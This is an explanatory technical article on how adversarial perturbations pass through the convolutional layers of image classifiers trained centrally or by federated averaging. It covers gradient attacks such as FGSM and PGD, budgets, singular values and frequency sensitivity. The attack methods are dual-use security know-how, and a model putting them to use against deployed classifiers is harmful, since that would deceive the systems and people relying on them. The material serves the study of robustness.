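# How adversarial perturbations propagate through convolutional layers in centralised and federated deep learning

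## Convolutional classifiers, evasion attacks and the two ways of training

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in image recognition, that turns a picture's pixel values into one score for each class on a fixed list. Its builders choose a sequence of operations, called layers, and training sets the numerical weights inside them from labelled examples. These networks classify ordinary photographs well, but a carefully chosen change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, can often make them give the wrong class. This change is called an adversarial perturbation and is written δ.

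Most image classifiers learn from data that one organisation gathered in one place. In federated learning, which researchers at Google named in 2016, the data stay with many owners, who train copies of the network, and a server averages the results. Both methods produce a stack of layers with fixed weights, and a perturbation does harm only if its effect persists through those layers to the output.

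### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The photographs in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes, measure 32 × 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the grid. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant:

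z(c, i, j) = b(c) + Σ W(c, d, u, v) · x(d, i + u, j + v)

Here x(d, i, j) is the value in input channel d at row i and column j. The sum runs over all input channels d and all offsets (u, v) inside the filter, and each filter c produces one output channel. Apart from the constant b, the operation is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output.

An activation function follows, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Pooling then shrinks the grid. Max pooling over 2 × 2 blocks keeps only the largest of the four values in each block. A convolution with a stride of 2 also shrinks the grid, because its filter moves two positions at a time.

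Many networks also contain normalisation layers, usually batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. In the finished network they are stored constants, so the layer multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another.

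*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) uses a network small enough to describe layer by layer. Its input is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels. The first convolutional layer has 32 filters of 5 × 5 weights, and pooling reduces its output to 32 channels of 14 × 14. The second has 64 filters, and pooling leaves 64 channels of 7 × 7, or 3,136 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, maps these to 512 numbers. After a ReLU, the final linear layer maps the 512 numbers to ten. Only about 52,000 of the network's 1,663,370 weights are in the two convolutional layers.

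The ten final numbers are the logits, one score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 3, 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others, so it is 1 if the first class is correct. A perturbation causes an error when it pushes the margin below zero.

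### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing its weights, while a poisoning attack tampers with training. The taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), places evasion in the deployment stage and poisoning in the training stage. A poisoner may alter training examples or change the model's parameters directly, for instance by sending false updates in federated learning.

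Backdoor attacks share features of both training-time attacks and evasion attacks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars so that the model learns to label them as birds. Later the attacker puts the same mark on any green car. The second step looks like evasion, but it works only because the first step changed the model's weights.

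An evasion attack needs only one participant with one altered picture. Studies of poisoning in federated learning, by contrast, often assume an attacker who controls up to 10% to 25% of the clients. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that for a popular keyboard app that share could mean more than ten million users.

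### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Training lowers the loss L, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights w fixed, computes the gradient of L with respect to the pixels x, and changes the pixels to raise the loss for the true label y.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

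δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

The attack changes every pixel value by ε, up or down, whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the best possible step if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for it to work. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, the attack produced an error rate of 87.15% in a convolutional network, which assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

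Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + s · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xᵗ, y)) )

Here s is the step size, and Π is the projection, which resets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began each run from a random point inside the permitted region. To see how much the starting point mattered, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better, though it does not rule out a rare, more damaging perturbation that such attacks would not find.

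### Norms and budgets

The budget ε limits the size of δ under a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, each value can change by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once, and if each changes by the full eight levels, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74.

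An ℓ2 budget permits different changes. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could shift every value of the same image by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by half the range. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues, for example, count in levels and so write the budget 8/255 as ε = 8.

Budgets can also be too large for a meaningful test. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier report of 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

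### What robust accuracy depends on

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on one model and uses it against another, hoping that both make the same mistake.

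NIST defines white-box access more strictly, requiring that the attacker also know the training data. It classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. The distinction hardly matters for FGSM and PGD, because they use the weights, the image and its label, but not the training set.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack alone can change the result. They trained a single CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images to make it more resistant, then attacked it in several ways with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

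| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on clean images | 86.0% |

An evaluator who tried only the last attack would have judged the network almost immune. Any attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may exist. A comparison between two networks is therefore fair only if both were tested with the same attack at the same strength.

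### Centralised training and federated averaging

Centralised training searches for weights that give a low average loss over one pooled dataset. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Federated training reaches its weights in rounds. Federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced, remains the most widely employed method of combining clients' work, according to the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. In round t the server chooses some clients and sends them the current weights wᵗ. Client k starts from those weights and runs SGD on its own nₖ examples, usually for several passes, which gives new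 weights wₖᵗ⁺¹. The client returns the weights and keeps the data. The server then takes the average, in which clients with more examples count for more:

wᵗ⁺¹ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖᵗ⁺¹

where n is the number of examples that the participating clients hold between them.

Suppose that every client takes part and makes one gradient step of size η on all its data. Its new weights are wᵗ − η∇Fₖ(wᵗ), where Fₖ is its average loss. The server's average is then wᵗ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n)∇Fₖ(wᵗ). The weighted sum of the clients' gradients equals the gradient on the pooled data, so the round is equivalent to one step of centralised gradient descent. The two methods differ when clients take more than one step before the server averages their weights. From the second step on, each client computes its gradient at a different point, and the clients' weights move apart, which is called client drift.

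In practice, clients take many local steps per round because communication is slow and local computation is fast. In one of McMahan and colleagues' MNIST settings, each client held 600 images and made five passes over them in batches of ten, or 300 steps per round. On CIFAR-10, with images assigned to clients at random, FedAvg reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, compared with 86% for centralised SGD after 197,500 steps.

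FedProx, from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, restrains drift with a penalty. Each client minimises, at least approximately,

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − wᵗ‖²

in place of Fₖ(w) alone. The penalty adds μ(w − wᵗ) to the gradient, a pull back towards the weights that the server sent out. At an exact minimum the pull balances the client's own gradient, so the distance the client has moved equals ‖∇Fₖ(w)‖/μ, and for a given gradient a larger μ means a shorter move. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg commonly drops. With μ = 0, SGD as the local method and the same amount of work for every client, it reduces to FedAvg.

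### IID and non-IID clients

How far clients drift depends on how much their data differ. Client datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) when all come from the same distribution, as when an experimenter shuffles a dataset and splits it among the clients. They are non-IID when the distributions differ. For an extreme non-IID case, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 pieces and gave two to each of 100 clients, so most clients had examples of only two digits. With the 300-step setting, FedAvg took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID split and 229 on the sorted one.

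Most experiments now use an adjustable split. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave each of 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images and drew every client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions whose parameter α controls the skew. Clients approach holding a single class each as α approaches zero, and their mixes approach the same proportions as α grows. With ten equally common classes, a client's share of any one class averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of √(0.09/(α + 1)). A client therefore holds 50 images of a given class on average, with a standard deviation of about 143 at α = 0.1 and 15 at α = 100.

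Other experimenters reverse the draw and divide each class among the clients, for example 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% among five, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes. Clients then differ in how much data they have as well as in its mix, so training with the same α may not be equally difficult in two papers. As a rough guide, Nguyen and colleagues class α values up to 0.1 as extreme, about 0.3 to 1 as moderate, and 100 or more as nearly IID. They also warn that these artificial splits often make training look smoother than it is in real deployments, where clients vary widely in size and join and leave.

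Skew can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. In the most skewed settings that Hsu and colleagues tried, FedAvg reached only 30.1%, and changing the server's update rule to carry over part of the previous rounds' updates raised this to 76.9%. Robust accuracy against the best attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. A federated network may therefore score poorly under attack simply because its clean accuracy was already low.

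### Weights and copies

An evasion attack takes place after the network has been trained. Given the same architecture, weights and image, every layer computes the same values whether the weights came from one data centre or from a thousand phones, and the formulas for FGSM and PGD do not include clients or training rounds. Federated training can therefore affect the attack in two ways, through the weights it produces and through who holds copies of them.

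The second difference arises because the server has to send the model out in every round. As Avent and colleagues observe, any malicious client may therefore obtain it and mount a white-box attack. A client that took part only in an earlier round has an outdated copy, so an attack computed on that copy is, strictly, a transfer attack on the final model. Kim and Madaan (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use the name "internal evasion attacks" for one client's attempts to deceive the others at test time. Where clients adapt the shared model to their own data, the attacker's weights differ from the victim's. Xiong and colleagues study this situation, in which a client crafts an image against its own model and passes it to other clients.

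How much the extra copies matter depends on how a company would deploy a centrally trained model. If it keeps the model on a server and returns only labels, it withholds the weights from users. If it installs the model on every customer's phone, an attacker who extracts the weights can run PGD on them, just as a federated client could.

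## What one convolutional layer does to a perturbation

An adversarial image x + δ enters the first convolutional layer as a sum, and the layer treats the two parts separately. Write the layer as z = Kx + b, where K stands for the multiplying and adding that the filters do and b for the constants. The activation change, the difference between the layer's output on the perturbed image and on the clean one, is then

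K(x + δ) + b − (Kx + b) = Kδ

The constants cancel, and so does the image. What remains is the same filters applied to δ alone, whatever the picture shows.

The three-weight filter [−1, 2, −1], applied to a row of grey pixels with values 100, 120 and 90, gives −100 + 240 − 90 = 50. Adding −8, +8 and −8 to the pixels changes their values to 92, 128 and 82 and raises the output by 32, to 82. The same perturbation also raises the output by 32 on a flat stretch of 10, 10 and 10, from 0 to 32.

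The image does not affect K, but it still matters before and after the convolution. The attacker's gradient depends on the image, so δ differs from one image to the next. The ReLU that follows then passes or blocks a change depending on the clean value to which it is added.

### The layer as a matrix

Because K is linear, it can be written as one large matrix that multiplies all the input values at once. Each row of the matrix produces one output. It holds the filter's weights in the columns of the pixels under the window, and zeros everywhere else. For five pixels in a row, the filter [−1, 2, −1] gives

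```
 2  −1   0   0  −1
−1   2  −1   0   0
 0  −1   2  −1   0
 0   0  −1   2  −1
−1   0   0  −1   2
```

Each row repeats the one above it, moved one place to the right. The top right corner is −1 because this version wraps around, making the last pixel the left neighbour of the first. Most networks surround the image with zeros instead, which would turn the two corner entries into 0. With two-dimensional images and several channels, the same pattern appears in nested blocks.

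Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular outputs, stretching or shrinking each by a fixed factor called a singular value. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the layer's worst-case gain, the most by which it can multiply a perturbation's ℓ2 norm.

Finding the singular values directly takes a lot of computation because the matrix is so large. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 grid has a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix with about 4.3 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. That was the largest size that van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) could decompose by brute force in *LFA applied to CNNs*, and a matrix with a quarter as many rows and columns already took more than 400 seconds.

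### One small matrix for each frequency

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found a much faster way to compute the singular values of layers that wrap around at the edges. It relies on a convolution doing the same thing at every position, so moving the input one pixel to the right moves the output one pixel to the right. Qing and Li (2026), in *Muon-C*, give a short derivation of what follows from this property.

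Let p be a position on the grid and q an offset inside the filter. For each offset, collect the weights in a matrix W(q) with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The activation change at p is then Σ W(q) δ(p + q), summed over the offsets. Now let the perturbation be a single wave, δ(p) = c · exp(iω·p), where i is the square root of −1, ω is the wave's frequency in the two directions, and c lists its strength in each channel. Substituting gives

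Σ W(q) c exp(iω·(p + q)) = exp(iω·p) · A(ω) c, with A(ω) = Σ W(q) exp(iω·q)

The layer outputs a wave of the same frequency and changes only its amplitude in each channel, from c to A(ω)c.

The Fourier transform writes any perturbation on an n × n grid as a sum of n² such waves. Different waves are perpendicular, both before and after the layer, so their squared lengths add. The large matrix therefore splits into n² small ones, one A(ω) for each frequency. Sedghi and colleagues proved that the singular values of the layer are those of all these small matrices taken together. (A real image needs real waves, which combine ω with −ω, but the two frequencies have the same singular values.) For the layer with 64 channels, the split gives 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64. Using this kind of split, van Betteray and colleagues computed about a million singular values in 2.3 seconds.

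The small matrices show that how much a layer amplifies a perturbation depends on the perturbation's colour as well as its spatial pattern. Suppose that at some frequency a filter responds to red, green and blue with strengths 1, −1 and 0. Equal changes to red and green cancel, while equal and opposite changes reinforce each other and give a gain of √2.

Trained layers amplify some perturbations. In a 32-layer residual network (one whose blocks add their input to their output) for CIFAR-10, Sedghi and colleagues measured worst-case gains between 2.5 and 2.8. In a larger published network, ResNet V2, the layers nearest the input had the largest norms, and most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. An attacker therefore has thousands of independent directions that such a layer does not shrink. These figures exclude rescaling by batch normalisation.

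High gains do not seem necessary for accuracy. When Sedghi and colleagues repeatedly capped the singular values at 0.5 during training, the error on clean test images fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. They did not attack the resulting network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that random weights also keep a layer's gains within bounds.

When a layer has a stride of 2 in each direction, up to four different waves look identical on the coarser output grid, and the layer adds them together. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) showed that the layer's singular vectors are then combinations of those few waves.

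### Two filters worked through

With one channel in and one out, each A(ω) is a single number, and its size is the gain at that frequency. For [−1, 2, −1] the sum is

2 − exp(iω) − exp(−iω) = 2 − 2cos ω

A constant change has ω = 0 and a gain of 0, since the filter measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours. An alternating change (+ε, −ε, +ε, …) has ω = π. The output changes by ε + 2ε + ε = 4ε at a raised pixel and by −4ε at a lowered pixel, so the gain is 4.

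Random noise falls between the two. If every pixel changes independently with variance σ², the output variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ². The typical gain is therefore √6, or about 2.45.

The smoothing filter [¼, ½, ¼] has gain ½ + ½cos ω and prefers the opposite kind of change.

| Change to the row of pixels | Gain of [−1, 2, −1] | Gain of [¼, ½, ¼] |
|---|---|---|
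| Constant | 0 | 1 |
| Wave repeating every four pixels | 2 | 0.5 |
| Alternating | 4 | 0 |
| Independent random noise (root mean square) | 2.45 | 0.61 |

No pattern is strong against both filters. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the alternating change for the first filter and the constant change for the second, and in each case gets about 1.63 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Random noise has less effect because it spreads its energy over all frequencies, including those that the filter removes.

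A factor of 1.63 is modest because these filters have only three weights. For a single filter with N weights, the advantage over noise can reach √N if all the weights have the same magnitude and one wave fits them all. A 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights over three colour channels, which gives a limit of about 5.2, and 576 weights over 64 channels, which gives a limit of 24. The advantage is usually smaller for a layer with many filters because one perturbation cannot fit all of them equally well.

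An attacker using FGSM or PGD does not have to search for the matching pattern, because the last step in computing the gradient multiplies by the transpose of K. This makes the gradient a sum of copies of the first layer's filters, placed across the image and weighted by how much each output affects the loss.

The example also shows that an older shortcut can underestimate a layer's worst-case gain. The shortcut reshapes the filter bank into a small matrix and takes its largest singular value. For [−1, 2, −1], the matrix is a single row with a norm of √6, which is the gain for random noise and well below the true worst case of 4. Qing and Li explain that the reshaped matrix describes what happens to one isolated patch, whereas the patches in an image overlap.

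Overlap between windows can also limit an attack. Singular values measure ℓ2 gain, but many attacks have an ℓ∞ budget, under which the largest possible change to one output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the filter [1, 1, −1], this maximum is 3ε, and the pattern (+ε, +ε, −ε) achieves it. But the next window contains +ε, −ε and one pixel the attacker can still choose, so its output can change by at most ε. The ℓ2 gain over the whole row cannot exceed √5, or about 2.24.

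### Which frequencies attacks use

If convolutional layers are especially sensitive to waves, adding one well-chosen wave to every image should change unusually many predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato tested this on whole networks. They tried each frequency on a batch of images, picked the one that changed the most predictions, and compared it with random noise under the same ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, random noise changed between 5% and 8% of predictions in four architectures, while the single wave changed between 51% and 82%.

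Tsuzuku and Sato repeated the frequency scan on a network made only of dense layers and in most cases found no comparable weak spots. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from convolution and not just from the images. On MNIST, however, three of the four convolutional networks hardly reacted to the wave. LeNet and DenseNet were generally less sensitive than the other architectures, which Tsuzuku and Sato attribute to max pooling, a nonlinear operation that mixes frequencies.

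FGSM perturbations concentrated on the same sensitive frequencies, although the attack is not defined in terms of frequency. These frequencies were not always high, since the ImageNet networks in the study were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, approximated the mapping from the pixels to a hidden layer with one matrix, and searched for the perturbation that this matrix stretches most. Using only 64 images, they built a perturbation that fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

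More recently, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that PGD perturbations against ImageNet networks have little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. This probably conflicts less with Tsuzuku and Sato's result than it seems to, because PGD fits a perturbation to each image, while Tsuzuku and Sato's single wave had to work on all of them. Shao and colleagues also added up the power of all waves of similar frequency. There are more distinct waves at high frequencies than at low ones, so even white noise would show some rise.

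Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, offer some support for the idea that making a network ignore the frequencies attackers use also makes it robust. They split each convolution into a spatial filter for each channel and a separate step that mixes channels, left the spatial filters at their random starting values, and trained only the mixing. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, these networks resisted attacks better than fully trained ones. Smoothing the random filters, which lowers their gain at high frequencies as [¼, ½, ¼] does, increased robustness further. The random filters' advantage disappeared when both kinds of network were adversarially trained.

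Shao and colleagues tested this idea more directly. Among networks trained to imitate recordings from the human visual cortex, robustness correlated almost perfectly with the share of perturbation power in one middle frequency band (rank correlation 0.98). But when they trained other networks to rely on that band, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training networks to rely on low frequencies improved robustness modestly, even though it shifted their frequency profile much further than training on the brain recordings had. The frequency profile therefore describes which frequencies a network is sensitive to, but changing it does little by itself to remove the sensitivity.

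### How far one changed pixel reaches

Unlike a wave, which covers the whole image, a change to a single pixel affects only the outputs whose window includes that pixel. With a stride of 1, that is nine positions in each output channel for a 3 × 3 filter and 25 for a 5 × 5 filter.

The next layer widens the region by one position on each side, because its output can change wherever its window includes any of those nine positions. After L layers of 3 × 3 filters, the pixel can affect a square 2L + 1 positions wide, so a change in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image needs 16 layers to reach every position.

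Pooling speeds up the spread of a perturbation. In the MNIST network of McMahan and colleagues, a pixel that is not near the border can affect 5 × 5 positions after the first convolution. Pooling reduces this area to 3 × 3 on a 14 × 14 grid. The second convolution widens it to 7 × 7, and pooling reduces it to 4 × 4 on a 7 × 7 grid. One pixel out of 784 can then influence about a third of the positions in every channel.

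Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced a perturbation's spread through a residual network on CIFAR images. They subtracted each layer's output on the clean image from its output on the attacked one. In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and grew to strongly affect more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. Neighbouring pixels tended to share the vulnerability, which makes sense because two adjacent pixels share six of their nine 3 × 3 windows.

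However, spread alone does not cause an error, since some perturbations that spread just as strongly left the label unchanged. In one case the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, and in another only from 100% to 99%. The average size of the difference did not distinguish the 318 successful attacks from the 682 failed ones.

In a dense, or fully connected, layer one changed input reaches every output immediately. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, compare the two kinds of layer in a pair of lemmas about additive perturbations. They assume that the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. For a dense layer with M outputs and weight variance σ², the expected squared length of the activation change is

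E‖Wδ‖² = M σ² ‖δ‖²

For a convolutional layer C with weight variance σₖ², it is

E‖Cδ‖² = σₖ² Σᵢ |Sᵢ| δᵢ²

where |Sᵢ| is the number of outputs that input i can reach.

Suppose a 32 × 32 pixel colour image enters a layer with 32 output channels on the same grid, and one of its 3,072 input values changes by δ. The change reaches all 32,768 outputs in a dense layer, but only 9 × 32 = 288 in a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters. Networks commonly start training from random weights with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to each output, which is 2/3,072 for the dense layer and 2/27 for the convolutional one. The expected squared change, summed over the outputs, is therefore about 21.3δ² in both cases.

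The two layers therefore pass on the same total perturbation but differ in how they distribute it across their outputs. A typical affected output moves by about 0.27δ in the convolutional layer and by 0.026δ in the dense one. Altinses and Schwung, who study faulty sensors, conclude that convolution keeps a local fault visible, while a dense layer dilutes it.

The lemmas assume random weights, which limits what they imply about attacks. They average over weights chosen independently of δ, so they describe perturbations from noise or a broken sensor, and they correspond to the √6 in the filter example. An attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights, so the relevant quantity is the largest singular value, which the lemmas do not bound.

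### At the edge of the image

The Fourier argument assumed that images wrap around, which real images seldom do, but the difference in worst-case gain is small. Zero padding is the same as placing the image on an endless plane of zeros, convolving there and cropping the result. Cropping cannot lengthen a vector, so the gain cannot exceed the largest singular value of A(ω) over all frequencies, including those between the n² on the grid. For the filter [−1, 2, −1], the worst-case gain is 4 with wrapping, compared with 3.62 for zero padding on a row of four pixels and 3.99 on a row of 32.

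Van Betteray and colleagues saw the same trend in layers with 16 channels, where the two sets of singular values differed clearly on a 4 × 4 grid and nearly coincided on 32 × 32. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, used the relation to derive a guaranteed bound. Their method computes an upper bound on the wrap-around norm by repeatedly multiplying each small matrix by its own transpose, then applies a correction for zero padding. For 3 × 3 filters on a 32 × 32 grid, the correction after three such multiplications is about 4%.

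Padding can change how a perturbation affects the border pixels. The filter [−1, 2, −1] removes a constant change of ε everywhere except at the two ends of a zero-padded row, where a change of ε remains because the padded zeros stay fixed when the image changes. Other kinds of padding copy pixels, and so copy the perturbation too. If the padding repeats the edge pixel, that pixel counts twice in the window centred on it, and [¼, ½, ¼] gives it a weight of ¾ instead of ½.

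Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for traces of this in actual attacks. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of padding (zeros, mirrored pixels, repeated edge pixels and wrap-around), then attacked 1,000 test images and averaged the successful perturbations. In normally trained networks with 3 × 3 filters, ℓ∞ perturbations were fairly even across the image except in the outermost pixels or those next to them, where a gradient attack related to PGD made larger changes.

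Square, an attack based on random search, made much smaller changes at the border, possibly only because patches placed at random inside an image cover the edge less often. Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget were concentrated in the centre, where CIFAR-10 objects usually are. Those from the gradient attack were also larger at the border when the padding mirrored or repeated pixels, as expected from the double counting. Adversarial training removed most of the border effect under ℓ∞ budgets.

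The choice of padding also affected robust accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on their networks with 3 × 3 filters:

| Padding | Accuracy under attack, normal training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 8.5% | 36.9% |
| Mirrored pixels | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Repeated edge pixels | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Wrap-around | 4.7% | 32.1% |

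The two columns are not comparable because the normally trained networks faced much weaker attacks. Zero padding did best in both columns, but after adversarial training it barely beat mirrored padding, which was slightly more accurate on clean images (73.1% against 71.8%). Filter size mattered more for the normally trained networks. With zero padding, going from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 filters raised their accuracy under attack from 8.5% to 39.2% and lowered their accuracy on clean images by two points.

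Removing the padding lowered accuracy against the ℓ∞ gradient attack from 15.2% to 9.8% in normally trained networks, so the border cannot be the main source of the weakness. All these results come from one architecture and one dataset of small, centred objects, and results could differ for images with important content near the edge.

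## How the change grows or shrinks through a stack of layers

Every layer after the first convolution receives the activation change that the previous layer produced. A change can grow in one layer and vanish in the next, so its effect on the logits depends on how the layers combine as well as on each layer's gain.

### The first-order rule

Write hₗ for the output of layer l on the clean image and Δₗ for the activation change there, starting from h₀ = x and Δ₀ = δ. Close to its clean input, a layer behaves almost like a linear map:

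fₗ(hₗ₋₁ + Δₗ₋₁) ≈ fₗ(hₗ₋₁) + Jₗ Δₗ₋₁

The matrix Jₗ is the layer's Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Subtracting the clean output leaves Δₗ ≈ Jₗ Δₗ₋₁, and applying this from the first layer onwards gives

Δₗ ≈ Jₗ Jₗ₋₁ … J₂ J₁ δ

The Jacobian of a convolution is its matrix K for every image. The Jacobian of a ReLU is a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each positive clean value and a 0 for each negative one. Two convolutions with a ReLU between them therefore turn δ into K₂DK₁δ. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, write a whole network in this form. Training fixes the matrices K, but D depends on the image.

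The rule is exact as long as the perturbation does not switch any unit on or off. If a ReLU's clean input of 0.5 falls by 0.2, its output also falls by 0.2. If the input falls by 1, the output falls by only 0.5, to 0, which is half the drop the rule predicts. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step partly because such switches change the Jacobian.

### Multiplying the worst-case gains

A layer with worst-case gain σₗ cannot stretch any change by more than that factor, so ‖Δₗ‖ ≤ σₗ‖Δₗ₋₁‖. Applying this to all L layers gives

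‖Δ_L‖ ≤ σ_L · … · σ₂ · σ₁ · ‖δ‖

This bound holds for changes of any size, unlike the first-order rule. A ReLU contributes a factor of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. A function's worst-case gain is called its Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the many methods for estimating it.

This kind of analysis began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which drew wide attention to adversarial examples. The paper bounded the gain of each layer of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three dense layers that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The last column below shows these bounds multiplied together.

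| AlexNet layer | Bound on the layer's gain | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Dense 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Dense 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Dense 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

On these figures, a perturbation of length 1 could change the logits by nearly 800,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out. The product also depends on the particular weights, and Scaman and Virmaux obtained 36.2 million for another trained copy of AlexNet.

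The bound gives only an upper limit on how much a perturbation can grow. A layer with a spectral norm above 1 amplifies some perturbations, but not necessarily all of them. For example, the filter [−1, 2, −1] has a norm of 4 but removes a constant change entirely. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, state the same layer-by-layer inequality but wrongly conclude that a layer with a norm above 1 amplifies the incoming perturbation.

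### Why the product is too large

Suppose that [−1, 2, −1] is followed directly by the smoothing filter [¼, ½, ¼]. Their worst-case gains are 4 and 1, so the bound for the pair is 4. But the first filter reaches its maximum on the alternating change, which the second removes, and the second reaches its maximum on a constant change, which the first removes. At frequency ω the gain of the pair is

(2 − 2cos ω)(½ + ½cos ω) = 1 − cos² ω = sin² ω

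This is at most 1, and it reaches 1 at ω = π/2, where the wave repeats every four pixels. The first filter doubles that wave's amplitude and the second halves it. The bound is four times too large after two layers.

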